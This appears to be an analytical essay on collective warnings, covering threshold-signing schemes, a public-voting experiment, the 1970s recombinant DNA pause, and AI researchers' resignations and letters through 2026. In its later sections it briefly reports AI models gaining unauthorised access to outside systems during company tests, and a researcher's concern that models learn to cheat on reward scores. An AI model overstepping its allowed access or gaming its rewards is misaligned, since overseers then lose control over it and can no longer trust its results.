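Even a secure list may attract too few people. Signing takes some effort, which is wasted if the list fails. If publication with enough other signers is worth 10 points to an employee and the effort of signing takes away 1, she should sign only if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that enough others will. A private list can also have only a small advantage over speaking openly. In one of Cashman's examples, people were willing to sign a private list once conditions reached 0.618 on the model's scale, and to speak openly once they reached 0.643.

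The proposal assumes that an extra name never makes the other signatories less safe. Loury's account of self-censorship suggests how this could fail, since a well-known crank's signature might make listeners think worse of everyone else on the letter. A private list can also help mistaken people speak together, so we can't judge whether a warning is true by the number of names on it.

### An experiment with public votes

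*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), tested a related idea with 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students voted on whether the university should let transgender women compete in women's sports, and knew that the chancellor's office would receive the totals. About 80% thought voting in favour was the more socially acceptable choice.

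The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three voting rules. Some voted privately. Others knew that fellow students would see their names beside their votes. Students in the third group each chose a threshold, and their vote became public only if at least that share of voters had voted the same way.

| | Private | Public | Own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
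| Voted against inclusion | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Had their vote revealed | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Making votes public almost halved the share of students who voted against inclusion and reversed the overall result. When students could choose what percentage of voters had to agree with them before their names appeared, that share returned almost to its level under private voting, and a third of the group's votes were still revealed. Students who voted against inclusion typically chose a threshold of 75%, compared with 45% for those who voted in favour.

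This is good evidence that people hide unpopular views and that many will reveal them if enough others join them. It's weaker evidence that the threshold rule works as well as a secret ballot, because the researchers recruited fewer students than planned, and with roughly 100 in each group they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Braghieri and colleagues also didn't test Cashman's contract. A student's threshold counted everyone who voted the same way, including those whose names stayed hidden, whereas Cashman's signatories rely on other public names for protection. The students also risked disapproval from their peers, not their jobs.

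### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists gave a collective warning in the 1970s without any special system for collecting signatures. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

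Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a simpler way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many more laboratories would soon be able to do this work. Scientists who heard about the results at a conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and Berg went on to chair a committee on the risks.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

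About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the estimated risk. For the riskier work, scientists would use special laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

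The signatories of the 1974 letter had advantages that many people who give warnings lack. They worked out their position as a committee and published their names together, so none of them had to be the first to speak publicly. Boyer and Cohen were among the signatories, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as ignorance or envy. There was also no large industry to oppose them, since Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976.

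Critics objected that the scientists had framed the question too narrowly. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and concentrated on preventing accidents during the experiments. Most participants were biologists, and many wanted to use the technique. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to begin and end the pause.

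Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that time was short and other uses of the technology were still speculative. A wider debate might well have ended without agreement. But people outside the field could also contribute. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at local universities while a board of residents studied it. The board then recommended letting the work go ahead with additional safeguards.

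The accidents that the biologists feared never happened. For most of the experiments, the warning now looks like a false alarm, although the precautions may have prevented some harm. The pause also caused little disruption, because it delayed a limited set of experiments by about seven months. A pause in frontier AI development would cause far more, and Asilomar offers little evidence about how companies would respond to one.

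### AI warnings from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the one-sentence statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and public figures signed it too. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could support it. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously, as Yudkowsky had thought a fire alarm would.

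Later warnings came from people leaving AI companies. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril".

In July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so the organisers had probably collected most of them beforehand. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster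 than people can understand or control them.

This group was much larger than the 13 people behind "Right to Warn", but signing was probably also much safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, and an employee takes little risk by agreeing with her boss. The signatories also didn't ask any company to slow down at that point, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause. The list therefore shows that concern was widespread, but not how many employees would have signed a demand their employers opposed.

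Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working there and at OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

His claim that executives tone down their fears in the press describes something close to preference falsification. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that two senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, replied in support while still working at Anthropic.

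Marks also said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies support Coxon's claim that the fear is sincere, but they are weaker evidence that executives hide it. Amodei, for example, had already given his 25% estimate in public. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named an executive who said one thing in private and another in public. Safety researchers also probably worry more than most of their colleagues, so the views of three of them can't be taken as the whole company's.

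Coxon gave up Anthropic equity that was two months from vesting, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, according to Axios. He therefore had a financial reason to want OpenAI to do well, though he had criticised it as publicly as he had Anthropic.

### Why did Coxon's post spread so far?

Coxon said little that earlier critics had not already said, but he reached a far larger audience.

| Author | Date | Views on X |
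|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | More than 115 million within days |

Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's. The figures cover different lengths of time, and a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. But these limitations can't fully explain such a large difference.

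If researchers had been hiding their concern, Coxon may have made it easier for others to speak. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all responded quickly, as a threshold model would predict if they had been waiting for someone else to go first. The July list may already have lowered their thresholds. But this is a better explanation of why colleagues replied than of why millions of strangers read what they wrote.

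The researchers may also have become more worried. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Axios journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside the two companies for months, and wrote that these people sounded "increasingly spooked". This suggests that private concern was growing as well as becoming more public. The incidents also gave the public concrete examples to associate with the warning, which Leike did not have in 2024.

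Lichtenberg emphasises growing hostility to data centres. Several polls found that most Americans began to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% thought it was a bad idea to build them quickly, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. This hostility may be connected to fear of extinction through the affect heuristic, since people who dislike a technology tend to see it as more dangerous, though people can dislike a data centre without fearing extinction. The timing matches Sharma's post only loosely, because opinion was already turning when the post reached about a million views.

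The audience may also have grown because it was already large. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes this process. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. If many people are talking about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume the others know something, and some because they want approval.

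A simple model shows how people can reasonably copy one another's mistakes. Imagine 1,000 people decide, one after another, whether a technology is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can hear what everyone before her concluded. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own clue suggests it is safe, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the remaining answers add no evidence.

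If the two possibilities start out equally likely, and people follow their own clues whenever the evidence is balanced, the crowd will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority vote based on all 1,000 private clues would almost never be wrong. A crowd can also settle on false reassurance in the same way.

Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about exaggerated fears. One of their examples is the 1989 scare in the United States over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But they thought that campaigns to start a cascade often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have ignored for years. To reduce the harm from false alarms, they proposed more scientific review of regulations and a public database of risks. A database would help less with AI catastrophe, because experts don't agree on how large the risk is.

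A cascade can explain how a post gains its second 50 million views, but not why one post takes off and another doesn't. Chance may play a part, since an early share by someone with a large following could have been decisive. The other three explanations are compatible with a cascade, and one viral post can't distinguish them. Repeated anonymous surveys inside the companies would help. If private concern stayed level while public warnings increased, employees had probably been hiding their views. If both rose after July, the incidents would be a better explanation.

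Whichever explanation is correct, 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right about the danger. His and his colleagues' reasons would be just as strong if only a thousand people had read them.

### What followed by December 2026

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had responded by calling the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development.

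Prominent researchers kept giving warnings. In November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He was concerned that companies reward AI models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat.

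On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Under the plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

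The companies face a problem similar to the one facing the last two employees in Cashman's example, because each is reluctant to slow down unless its rivals do. A neutral body could collect their promises privately and announce them together. But unlike an employee, who fulfills her promise by signing a letter, a company could promise to slow down and keep training in secret. So an agreement would also need a reliable way to check what the companies were doing, which is one reason the July signatories asked governments for help.

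By 4 December members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law.

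Development continued in the meantime. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored the highest yet on a combined index of AI benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026).
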